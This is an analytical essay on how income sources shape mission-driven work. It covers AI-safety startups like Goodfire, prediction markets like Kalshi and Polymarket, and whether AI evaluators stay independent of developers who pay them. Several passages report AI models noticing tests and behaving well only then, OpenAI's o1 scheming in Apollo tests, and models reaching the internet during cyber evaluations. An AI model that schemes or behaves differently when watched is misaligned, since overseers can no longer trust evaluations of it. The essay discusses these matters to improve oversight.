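A public estimate of catastrophic risk does badly on all three questions. Suppose a group publishes the probability that an AI accident will kill at least a million people in the next ten years. Everyone who plans around the estimate might benefit, but they can all read it for free. The estimate is also nearly impossible to check. If one group says 1% and another says 5%, the catastrophe probably won't happen whichever is right, and after ten years nobody will have learned much about which group was better. A payer may also not want an accurate number.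 An AI developer might prefer a low one, and a company that sells safety products might prefer a high one.

Such an estimate therefore needs a grant or donation, though donors can't tell a good estimate from a bad one either. But they can pay for things that make good work more likely, such as published reasoning, several independent teams, and related questions that resolve within a year. Businesses do pay for forecasts about their own decisions, but those are different products.

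A founder can test many of these guesses before raising any money. Suppose the company offers its monitor for $30,000 a year and charges $10,000 extra for a regular search for rare, dangerous failures. If 4 of the first 40 customers buy the extra, it brings in $40,000, which is too little to pay for one researcher. The company could still do the research by funding it from the $1.2 million it earns from the basic product, but the founder should tell investors this before they buy shares. If 30 customers buy it, the $300,000 in sales is much better evidence than customer interviews that the work the mission needs can also earn money.

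### Conjecture, Elicit and Goodfire

Three companies with roots in AI safety show how the questions work in practice and where the test is easy to misapply. They are too few to prove that the test predicts anything.

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 with venture backing, planned to support its alignment research by selling products. One early product, Verbalize, turned speech into text. Verbalize passes on all three questions, because the people who buy transcription software get the benefit, can read the result, and waste their time if it's full of errors. But these customers weren't buying alignment research, so passing the test doesn't show that the sales help the mission. They help only if the company makes a profit and then chooses to spend it on research. Hobbhahn's example of a product that pays for safety research has the same arrangement. A company that relies on it needs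 some way to protect the research budget, because its customers won't do that.

Elicit is closer to its original mission. It grew out of Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break an AI system's reasoning into steps that people can check, and became a separate company in 2023. Its product helps researchers find scientific papers and extract information from them. A researcher who uses it to collect results from 200 papers saves a lot of time, can check some of the numbers against the papers, and may publish a mistake if they are wrong. So customers have good reason to reward accuracy. They have less reason to care whether an accurate answer came from checkable steps or from one step that nobody can follow, though that difference was central to Ought's research. Income from customers should support that research as long as checkable steps also make the answers better. This is an inference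 from what Elicit sells, not a finding about how it spends its money.

Goodfire, which Ho co-founded, sells interpretability itself, so its income is the most closely tied to its research. The company announced its first $7 million in August 2024, in a round that included Mythos Ventures, one of the safety-minded funds mentioned earlier. The announcement, reproduced in 01net's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box of Generative AI*, describes Goodfire as a public benefit corporation and includes mitigating catastrophic risks among its aims. Goodfire raised another $50 million in April 2025. According to Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), the investors included the AI developer Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability research one of the best bets for making AI models understandable. Goodfire raised a further $150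 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

That makes $207 million in under two years, far more than most safety nonprofits could hope to raise. It supports the claim that companies can reach a larger pool of money. But all of it came from investors, so it is weak evidence that customers will pay enough to keep the research going.

Goodfire's plan has also become more specific. In 2023, Ho imagined interpretability software as a downloadable package, probably open source, with businesses paying for security and support. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the February 2026 round, describes a platform that the company uses for its own research and with selected customers. Both can use it to find out why a model behaves as it does, change or monitor its behavior, or learn something new from a scientific model. Goodfire reports that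 it halved how often a language model made things up, and that it found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease inside a model built by the company Prima Mente. These are Goodfire's own claims, but customers can check results of this kind.

The company still publishes research whose value to customers is less obvious. In June 2026 it published work on detecting when a model identifies its input as a test, which matters for safety because the model might behave well only during tests. In October, its researcher Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons (the small computing units inside a model) are much easier to understand than the field had believed. In preliminary checks of one language model, he estimated that about 90% of the neuron directions he counted had one main function. Some people at OpenAI greeted this as a historic breakthrough. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*,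 a post on his AI newsletter, considered the work important but thought some of the claims, and much of the excitement, went too far.

Venture funding hasn't stopped Goodfire from doing basic research or publishing it. But the company is young, and nobody can observe what the same people would have published with a grant. Publishing also helps Goodfire recruit researchers and impress customers, so basic research may bring in more income than it appears to. A harder test would be deciding whether to publish a method that was valuable mainly because competitors didn't have it.

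OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations working inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers fix problems, and will publish some of what they learn. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. That may be fine for an interpretability company, since OpenAI gets the benefit and its researchers can judge the tools better than almost anyone. But like everyone else, they can't easily confirm that a model has no hidden aims, as described above.

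The arrangement also counts against one part of Hobbhahn's worry, since at least one developer of the most advanced models wants this work. OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The two sides didn't reach a deal. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers, according to IT之家's summary of The Information's report, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Their reasoning was commercial, but staying independent probably also served the mission, because a sale could have left other developers without the tools. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, though, so even an independent Goodfire could find it costly to upset one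 of them.

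## Judging what its income does to a forecasting platform

Whoever pays a forecasting platform influences mainly which questions people get to forecast, whereas a software company's customers influence it mainly through the features they ask for. A platform can forecast every question accurately and still do little for its mission if hardly any of those questions matter to anyone's decisions.

### How each kind of income selects questions

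A prediction market that charges trading fees earns more when people trade more. At a fee of 1%, $1 billion of sports trading brings in $10 million, while $50,000 of trading on an AI-risk question brings in $500. If an employee needs two days to write clear rules for the AI question and settle disputes about it, the platform probably loses money on it. Sports matches also end within hours, so traders can bet their winnings again the same evening, while a question about AI in 2035 ties up their money for years.

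A sponsor pays for its own question, whether or not the question is popular. Some markets let anyone sponsor a question by adding money to the pool that users trade against. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *Betting on the future via prediction markets, with Stephen Grugett of Manifold* (2024), Grugett, a Manifold co-founder, explained that a bigger pool lets traders win more by correcting a wrong price. The extra money therefore works like a reward for information.

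The sponsor can also cap the cost. In a design by the economist Robin Hanson, a sponsor who opens a yes-or-no market at 50% can lose at most *b* × ln 2, where *b* sets how much money it takes to move the price. With *b* at $10,000, the sponsor loses at most about $6,900, however many people trade. This subsidy could make a question worth traders' time even if its fees would come to only $500. But the subsidy goes to the traders, so the platform still has to charge the sponsor for its own work.

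A company that pays for forecasts wants answers it can use. Before signing a contract, for example, it might need to know whether the supplier will deliver by March. It may also want to keep the answer from its competitors, in which case the public gains little from the forecast, however good it is.

A grant rewards work on the donor's priorities. Open Philanthropy justified its 2024 grant to Metaculus partly on the grounds that it could lead to more accurate forecasts in fields relevant to its own work, such as AI and biosecurity. This suits people who share those priorities, but a question about crop failures in a region where the donor doesn't work may go unfunded, even if thousands of farmers would use the answer.

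### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi and Polymarket are the two largest real-money prediction markets. Kalshi operates under the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Polymarket's main platform operates outside US regulation, though the company opened a regulated US platform in late 2025.

Investors have put billions of dollars into both Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi had raised $2.685 billion by August 2026, according to The Defiant's *Two Prediction Markets Shut Down Hours Apart*. It raised another $1 billion in October at a valuation of $40 billion (Reuters, *Kalshi raises US$1 billion at US$40 billion valuation*), bringing its total to about $3.7 billion. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has put $1.6 billion into Polymarket. Dina (2026), in *Trump Jr’s fund 1789 Capital leads a $1bn round*, reported a further $1 billion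 round that valued Polymarket at $21 billion.

Neither platform began mainly as a sports betting site. In October and November 2024, around the US presidential election, politics made up 90% of trading on Kalshi and 65% on Polymarket, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). Kalshi introduced sports markets around the turn of the year, and by March 2025 they made up 78% of its volume, according to monthly figures in Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026).

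Polymarket shifted towards sports later. Sports rose from 38% of its volume in December 2025 to 57% in May 2026, and to 82% in July, during the football World Cup. People traded a combined $53 billion on the two platforms that month. Sports made up 78% of Kalshi's July volume, down from 91% in December, because cryptocurrency trading had grown faster than sports trading. For the 30 days to 20 November 2026, UA.News' *Kalshi institutional trading volume rises 4,124%*, a summary of a Fortune report, puts sports and parlays at about 85% of Kalshi's volume. Finance and economics together made up less than 1%.

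Parlays make these volumes look bigger than they are. A parlay is a single bet on several outcomes that pays only if all of them happen. If someone stakes $1 on a parlay to win $99, Kalshi counts $100 of volume, according to Sports Illustrated's *Kalshi Just Hit a Record $14.8 Billion in April*. A traditional bookmaker would count only the $1.

Revenue gives a better idea of what the platform depends on. Sacra's analyst profile, *Kalshi*, estimates that the company's annualised revenue grew from about $25 million at the end of 2024 to $735 million a year later and $5 billion in October 2026. Kalshi says that more than $1 billion of its annualised revenue comes from outside sports, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Becomes $40 Billion Company With New Funding Round* (2026). If both figures are about right, sports bring in almost four-fifths of its revenue.

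Kalshi also claims more than $1 trillion of annualised trading, including more than $8 billion on politics. Its average fee would then be about half a percent of volume, and at that rate political markets would earn very roughly $40 million a year. The true figure could be quite different, because fees vary between products and politics was unusually popular just before the November midterm elections. An income of $40 million would be less than 1% of Kalshi's revenue, but it would easily pay for a team to write good political questions. So some serious questions can pay for themselves, although managers who want the company to grow have much more reason to focus on sports.

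Venture funding alone doesn't explain the change, because both companies already had it when most of their trading was on politics. The end of the election and US regulation also contributed. Scott Alexander argues in *Mantic Monday*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that regulators tolerated sports betting but disliked markets on subjects such as war. He thinks this is why Polymarket, which was mostly offshore, offered more questions on geopolitics.

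The investors do make the change harder to reverse. Those who bought shares at a $40 billion valuation need Kalshi to grow much more, and without sports the company would have about a fifth of its present revenue. Its co-founder Luana Lopes Lara has predicted that sports will become a much smaller part of the business, but the products Kalshi plans to add are mostly financial, such as indices and perpetual futures (contracts on an asset's price that never expire). Kalshi also plans markets on the future cost of computing power, an exception that may interest AI forecasters.

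Sports income carries a legal risk too. New York's attorney general has sued Kalshi, alleging that it is an illegal gambling business, in a case that could cost it up to $36 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Polymarket Aims to Double Valuation With $1 Billion Funding Round* (2026). Utah has criminally charged the company and two of its executives. The CFTC sides with the platforms, arguing that federal law overrides state law. If the states win, Kalshi may have to run its markets on politics and economics without the sports revenue that now pays for most of the company.

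### Manifold's attempt at real money

Manifold tried to make a similar change and then reversed it. The company started with a grant from Alexander's ACX programme, and his readers became its first users. It also took money from private investors, including Patrick McKenzie, the host of Complex Systems.

In 2024, Manifold began preparing to let people win cash. Its staff would choose markets with clear rules on interesting or socially important topics, and winners would receive a second currency that they could exchange for dollars. Manifold relied on US sweepstakes law, which allows some contests with cash prizes. Grugett expected a few popular markets to attract most of the cash trading, so users could keep making play-money markets about their dogs or sumo wrestling. The cash feature, called sweepcash, ran from September 2024 to 28 March 2025, according to *Manifold (prediction market)*,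 an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

The plan affected the play-money markets before it started. Manifold had given its play money, mana, generously to new users and used it to subsidise markets. A comment on *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* explained that the move towards cash required much tighter control of the mana supply. Traders as a group could no longer expect to come out ahead.

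In a letter to its investors, Manifold gave two main reasons for ending sweepcash. First, sweepstakes had been a way around rules that kept elections and sports off regulated markets, but the government had since relaxed those rules, and Kalshi was in a better position to benefit. Second, fewer people used sweepcash than the company expected. It made the site confusing, and users strongly associated Manifold with play money. Manifold also claimed that sign-ups and activity began to rise after the shutdown. The letter's author had an obvious reason to present the retreat to investors as good news, but no reason to invent the disappointing usage.

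Manifold, by then a team of three, decided to earn money from companies instead. It planned a job board and sponsored forecasting tournaments for technology and finance firms that want to recruit its users. This should give Manifold reason to favor different questions than a trading fee would. An AI company hiring through Manifold might want to see how candidates forecast hard technical questions, and the letter also announces a plan to become the leading platform for AI forecasting. But Manifold would now have reason to look for users these firms want to hire, which probably excludes a nurse who is excellent at forecasting hospital admissions.

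Play money doesn't remove the conflict between income and accuracy either. In 2024, a regular user complained that Manifold sold mana, its play money, to bad forecasters who wanted to keep playing, while hoping that companies would one day pay for good forecasts. Those players and companies want different things from the site, though a market needs some bad forecasters because good ones profit from their mistakes.

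### Metaculus, Guesstimate and Squiggle

Metaculus earns nothing from trading, because its users stake no money. Open Philanthropy gave it $11.25 million in total: $2.75 million in the 2024 grant, and $5.5 million and $3 million for its platform. Open Philanthropy also paid Metaculus $100,000 under a contract for a tournament on the future of machine learning. Other organisations pay for tournaments and forecasting services.

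Metaculus named biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI as its main areas of focus when it became a public benefit corporation in 2022. Open Philanthropy mentioned two of these when it explained its 2024 grant. We can't tell from this overlap whether the donor influenced the platform's choice or looked for a platform that already shared its interests. Open Philanthropy has since closed its forecasting fund.

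It's harder to tell how Metaculus is doing financially today. As a private company, it doesn't have to publish accounts, while a US charity of its size would have to file a public tax return each year. Metaculus promised to report annually on the commitments in its charter, but it could keep that promise without disclosing how much clients pay or whether their fees have replaced the grants. Anyone thinking of funding it should ask for those figures.

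Gooen, the founder of Guesstimate and Squiggle, chose not to look for either traders or large business customers. He worried about losing sight of the researchers he wanted to help, and he has given several other reasons for not building the tools as companies. The market was small, and he thought reaching a larger one would probably mean building something else. He didn't know which product might succeed. He doubted that Squiggle offered large companies enough, especially once language models could do more of the same work. He would have been more optimistic if the business had looked easy and he'd had a co-founder to run it. He also preferred working with altruists to negotiating contracts with big firms.

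Grants weren't easy to get either. QURI usually asked for much less than $1 million at a time, but it still struggled because most of its potential donors had moved on to other fields, such as technical AI safety. By 2026, Gooen was doing most of the work himself. He felt limited by his computing budget and thought very advanced AI might arrive soon, so he accepted an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, and QURI moved into maintenance mode.

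The nonprofit still has enough money to keep the tools online for years. It avoided the mission drift that Gooen feared from commercial customers, but it also stopped improving the tools. A company might have paid for a larger team that could carry on without its founder. But a company might also have failed within two years and closed Guesstimate, so this case doesn't show that Gooen was wrong to choose a nonprofit.

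### What company clients pay for

Adam Siegel has sold forecasting software to organisations for 20 years, first through Inkling Markets, which he founded in 2006, and since 2014 through Cultivate Labs. Together, the two firms have worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. After going through his records in 2026, Siegel reported that clients had cancelled because they couldn't get enough employees to take part, or because their leaders ignored the forecasts. He reported that none had ever cancelled because the forecasts weren't accurate enough, or because the software or his team was poor.

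He says some of the forecasts that leaders ignored were strikingly accurate, including ones about product demand, launch dates and budget overruns. In his experience, managers welcomed forecasts that supported what they already wanted to do. They usually didn't act on unwelcome ones, because that might have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

This is a supplier's account of his own clients, and he has a reason to blame their office politics rather than his product. A client who has lost faith in the forecasts may politely say that the staff are too busy. Clients who never use the forecasts may also never find out how accurate they are. But he gains little by telling future customers that many organisations get no use out of what he sells. His account is probably good evidence that weak demand is a problem, but not that accuracy never matters.

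If he is right, income from companies does little to reward accuracy. Suppose one supplier spends $200,000 on making its forecasts 10% more accurate, while another spends the same amount on short reports that executives enjoy reading. The second supplier will probably keep more clients. Siegel's own firm now puts live forecasts inside a broader description of how the future might go, because he thinks leaders understand a few plausible futures better than a single probability such as 63%. This may lead companies to use forecasts in more decisions, though some clients might enjoy the description and ignore the forecasts in it.

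Siegel thinks donors have the opposite bias. They pay for accuracy, new platforms and tournaments because they can measure the results, and hardly anyone pays to find out how an organisation comes to act on a forecast.

### Do prediction markets turn into casinos?

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who writes a newsletter about the field, argues in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026) that prediction markets struggle to influence decisions, so there is a temptation to turn them into casinos. He contrasts them with the stock market, where buying shares in a company can help it succeed. He also says Kalshi's front page has little in common with older proposals such as Hanson's markets on whether a company should fire its chief executive.

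A simple example shows why Sempere's brief argument is plausible. Suppose 1,000 traders each put $100 into a market that charges 1%. Together they get back $99,000 of their $100,000, so they lose $1 each on average, whatever the outcome. Some of them win, but as a group they need a reason other than profit to trade. They might enjoy betting, overestimate their own skill, or want protection against a loss elsewhere. A sponsor who needs the answer could also add enough money to make trading worthwhile. If nobody plans to use the answer, there won't be a sponsor, and the platform mostly has to attract people who like to bet, many more of whom like to bet on football than on the governance of AI.

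Defenders of popular markets reply that these markets help serious ones. In its October announcement, Kalshi argued that each new participant adds liquidity (money available to trade against), which supports new markets. Someone who joins to trade on football may stay to trade on an election. Traders who get good at spotting wrong prices can use the same skill on a question about inflation, and sports fees can pay for the software and lawyers that every market needs.

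Pew Research Center's monthly figures allow a rough test. The table adds up trading on Kalshi and Polymarket.

| Topic | July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | $0.87B | $11.90B | $42.01B |
| Cryptocurrency | $0.35B | $2.16B | $7.26B |
| Politics | $0.26B | $2.36B | $0.90B |
| Everything else | $0.54B | $1.07B | $2.83B |

Over the whole year, trading on politics more than tripled while sports trading grew 48-fold. Defenders would expect this if a little of the sports boom spilled over. But in the last six months, sports trading grew three and a half times and politics fell by 62%. A steady spillover should have prevented such a large fall, unless there was much less political news to trade on. The "everything else" category kept growing, but it includes bets on what celebrities will say as well as bets on the economy.

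The data are also too crude to settle the argument. Sports Illustrated reported that Kalshi's markets outside sports and cryptocurrency shrank between March and April 2026, while Pew Research Center's figures show them growing by about 6%, perhaps because the two sort contracts differently. More importantly, trading volume doesn't measure how accurate the prices are. Several thousand people had staked $6 million on a Polymarket question about whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power, and Alexander thought its price was probably about as accurate as anyone could get. That kind of market might benefit from being on a popular platform even if it makes up a tiny share of the trading.

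There is less evidence on skill. Professional traders have arrived on Kalshi, where institutions traded $26.3 billion in October 2026, up from $623 million in April, according to UA.News' summary. But the economist Karl Whelan suggested that much of this growth may come from funds and bookmakers that sell sports parlays to ordinary customers. Another economist, Eric Zitzewitz, described some institutions as specialists in exploiting retail traders' mistakes. These firms might do the same on political questions, but they will go wherever amateurs bet the most money.

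A few institutions use Kalshi for real decisions. A recycling company protected itself against changes in the price of cardboard, and an environmental hedge fund traded on an auction of carbon allowances. Sempere's argument is weakest in cases like these, because the traders had something at stake outside the market. So far, such trades are only a small part of institutional trading.

Liquidity on a popular platform may even draw traders away from serious questions elsewhere. The Defiant calculated that Kalshi and Polymarket took 93% of trading across 40 prediction markets in one 30-day period in the summer of 2026, while two small ventures, Trepa and Fireplace, shut down within hours of each other. A new platform with better questions would struggle to attract traders because they can find more money to trade against on the big ones.

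A fairer test would use a serious question that recurs often, such as the US central bank's interest-rate decision, which is announced eight times a year. Researchers could compare the accuracy of Kalshi's markets on these decisions, and the gap between buying and selling prices, before and after Kalshi introduced sports. If both improved much more on Kalshi than on financial markets that forecast the same decisions, the defenders would have good evidence.

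### Research that a platform pays for

Studies like this need money and data, and the platforms have both. In July 2026, Polymarket announced the Polymarket Institute, which will support academic research on prediction markets. *Polymarket launches institute to fund independent academic research on prediction markets* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how the institute is supposed to stay impartial. The first 12 fellows, all doctoral researchers, will each receive a single payment of $10,000 and more access to Polymarket's data than outsiders get. They may not trade on Polymarket or similar platforms while they take part. They must publish their work with their code, and can do so in any journal, even if the results embarrass the company.

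Polymarket gives the money as a university gift rather than as sponsored research. A company that sponsors research typically pays for specified work and may negotiate a right to see the results before publication. A gift normally comes without such rights. Brian Jabarian, the institute's scientific director, says the gift arrangement legally rules out any editorial influence. He takes no personal payment for the role.

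These are useful protections. The right to publish prevents Polymarket from blocking a bad result, and the duty to publish makes it harder for anyone to withhold one unnoticed. Because each fellow is paid only once, they have no renewal to lose. The 12 payments total $120,000, which is less than Polymarket earns in an hour if its annualised revenue is $1.2 billion, as Bloomberg's sources claim.

But a gift protects the research only after someone has chosen the researcher. The institute is a branch of Polymarket, its managing director is the company's head of data, and Polymarket pays for everything without disclosing the total. Polymarket could avoid awkward findings by picking fellows who study how markets combine information over those who study gambling addiction. There is no sign of this yet, since applications only opened in August.

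The data may also matter more to a fellow than the money. A student could find $10,000 elsewhere, but someone whose thesis relies on special access to Polymarket's records might be careful not to annoy the company. Polymarket could reduce both problems by letting an outside panel choose the fellows, and by promising them access to the data for, say, five years, whatever they find. It could also publish the topics of the applications it turned down, so that others could check them for a pattern.

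### Signs that income is steering a platform

The question mix is the easiest thing to check from outside. An evaluator can list 20 questions that matter to the mission before looking at the site, then check each year how many of them the platform asks and how many people forecast each one. This is a better measure than sports' share of trading, because that share can rise during a World Cup and a small share of a huge platform can still be more than everything on a small one. Alexander tried something similar with a list that included whether AI will be misaligned and whether building more housing lowers rents. He suspected that Kalshi and Polymarket weren't asking the right questions. Many of the questions he wanted would take years to resolve or be hard to judge, so a platform that depends on trading fees has little reason to add them.

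Resolution quality means how fairly and sensibly a platform decides what happened. In March 2025, Polymarket traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States pushed for a vote to declare that it had. By Alexander's account, a Polymarket employee first recommended the correct answer, "no", but switched to "yes" when it was too late to change the result. But famous mistakes are weak evidence of how often platforms make them, because Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand. A funder should ask what percentage of resolutions users dispute, how many of those an independent reviewer would overturn, and whether the people who decide can also bet. If disputes become more common on serious questions but not on sports, the platform is probably putting its effort into sports.

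Changes in what outsiders can download are another sign. Polymarket's international platform records its trades on a public blockchain, so other firms can analyse them without asking permission. Kalshi's public data don't show which contracts its institutional customers trade. A platform may have good privacy reasons to withhold some records, but donors should worry if it closes off old forecasts or accuracy scores just as it starts selling data, and worry more if it hides only the questions on which it did badly.

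Staff time is harder to see from outside and often changes first. A platform can keep its public questions online for years after its staff stop improving them. Its board could ask each quarter how many hours staff spent on questions that nobody pays for, and what the engineers built for paying customers instead. Work for paying customers can also help the public. When Alexander asked people at Polymarket for new features, they told him they were too busy making their market rules clearer. Traders who pay fees want clear rules because they hate losing on a technicality, and those rules also benefit people who only read the forecasts.

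## Judging whether an AI evaluator is independent of its payers

An AI evaluator's findings are much harder to check than a forecast, which anyone can score once the event has happened. If an evaluator reports that a model shows no sign of scheming, most readers can't repeat the test, because they have neither the model nor the data. They have to decide how far to trust the evaluator, and they usually start by asking who pays it. That's sensible, but a developer can also affect a result without paying anything.

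### How an honest evaluator can still mislead

Someone has to choose the evaluator, pay it, give it access to the model and approve its report, and someone may also own it. The AI developer often has several of these roles, and each can bias what the public reads even if nobody lies.

Suppose five evaluators would each assess the same model honestly, but two would call its risks serious and three would call them minor. A developer that knows how each evaluator tends to judge risk can hire one of the three. The report will be honest, but the public will never learn that two evaluators would have called the risks serious. If other developers do the same, the stricter evaluators will run short of work.

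Payment can affect how hard an evaluator looks for flaws. Suppose a test detects a dangerous flaw in a model 80% of the time. An evaluator that reports every alarming result will catch the flaw at that rate. Another evaluator, worried about upsetting its client with a false alarm, repeats the test after an alarming result and reports the flaw only if it appears again. If the two runs are independent, this second evaluator will report the flaw only 64% of the time. Its staff may think of the second test as extra care, but they don't repeat tests that give reassuring results.

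What an evaluator can find depends on its access to the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. An evaluator that can only send questions to a model and read its answers may therefore see it at its best. Public funding doesn't solve this problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, couldn't properly test whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked.

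A developer that can block publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. If it reviews ten reports and approves only the seven reassuring ones, readers will think tests rarely find problems.

Owners influence which clients an evaluator takes on and how much income it can afford to lose. Venture investors might also hope to sell the evaluator to an AI developer, and OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire.

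### What happened when auditors stopped depending on factories

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Those with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they choose and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

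The researchers picked about half of the plants at random for the new system, while the others kept the old one. Plants in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

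Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked plants under the old system without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely put pollution within the legal limit, often just under it. The new system cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

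Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't chosen and paid them, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This may be the most useful result for anyone judging an AI evaluator, because it suggests that a good record under one arrangement doesn't guarantee good work under another.

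The old system also had safeguards. An audit firm couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a full audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

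The trial can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every treated plant got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. A plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks alone would do little if plants could keep hiring auditors known for being lenient. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries, but they cite a study of credit ratings with consistent results. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

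### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI evaluators are in a similar position. The developer normally chooses who tests its models, and the same few developers return with each new model. Of the 16 assessments listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, 12 were of OpenAI's models. We can't infer from this how much of Apollo's income comes from OpenAI, but Apollo would lose most of this kind of work if OpenAI stopped inviting it. Apollo has still published unflattering results, such as its finding that OpenAI's o1 used scheming as a strategy in tests. It has also been willing to withhold a verdict, declining to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

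AI has no equivalent of Gujarat's central pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one that AI companies would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start it by bringing together its founding members and providing the first money. No evaluator would then depend on a single developer's fee. But the Forum's members are AI developers, so if the Forum also picked the evaluators, developers would be choosing their auditors together.

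Random assignment would also be difficult. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, all trained to take the same measurements, whereas very few organisations can test the most advanced models for scheming, and they use different methods.

AI evaluations are harder to re-check than measurements of sulphur dioxide from a chimney, for which two laboratories can expect similar numbers. Evaluators don't agree on how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer, so if two of them get different results, it isn't clear which one is wrong. A simpler start would be for a second team to rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same version of the model and see whether it gets the same numbers. The developer would have to keep that version available, and the first team would have to hand over its full method.

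Gujarat's plants apparently cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on accurate readings. An AI developer can often ignore a truthful report, though laws that require audits could change this.

### Four ways to handle developers' money

METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, which excludes many potential donors who care about its work. It still depends on developers for access, because they decide which unreleased models it can test.

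Transluce got 38% of its 2025 revenue from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It received no money from the developers themselves that year, though its policy would allow it. To protect its independence, Transluce refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. Staff, board members and contractors can't evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers.

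When Transluce publishes findings about a particular system, it discloses funding from that system's developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or their employees. Disclosing competitors' funding is important because a donor at Anthropic might welcome a harsh report about OpenAI. The figures known so far don't show whether the donations have had any effect, but readers can use them to decide which results to examine more carefully. Knowing who METR's donors are mostly doesn't help with this.

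Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a venture-backed company that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and helps developers defend against them. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. It also said that it had millions of dollars in annual revenue and worked "side by side" with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but didn't break down how much each client paid. OpenAI listed the company among its "independent third party labs" in survey answers published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Irregular is a separate company from OpenAI, but it has a commercial reason to keep OpenAI happy.

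Irregular's business model suits a developer that wants to fix its weaknesses, because the developer gains from a tester who finds them and can check for itself whether a simulated break-in succeeds. The test results are less convincing when the developer uses them to reassure the public. In 2026, OpenAI reported that problems with test set-ups and controls at two external partners had let its models reach the public internet during cyber evaluations. No evidence links such mistakes to how an evaluator is funded.

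OpenAI offers payment to every outside assessor. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), this can be money or help with the cost of using its models, some assessors decline it, and it never depends on the results. This rules out paying more for favorable findings, but an evaluator may still wonder whether a harsh report will lose it the next contract.

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set common rules in a standard called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Requirement 2.3, as Transluce describes it, obliges evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations. This is useful because outsiders need to know an evaluator's rules to catch it breaking them. But METR's ban on donations from developers' employees and Transluce's acceptance of them could both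 fit the requirement, so a reader who learns that an evaluator meets it still has to look up the evaluator's policy.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The nonprofit Epoch AI ran into trouble over funding it hadn't disclosed. In November 2024, it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished math problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%, and that day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

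Most readers didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians didn't know either, a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from revealing the funding until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

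OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said the company had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Six contributors told Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, that they hadn't known about OpenAI's exclusive access, and most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

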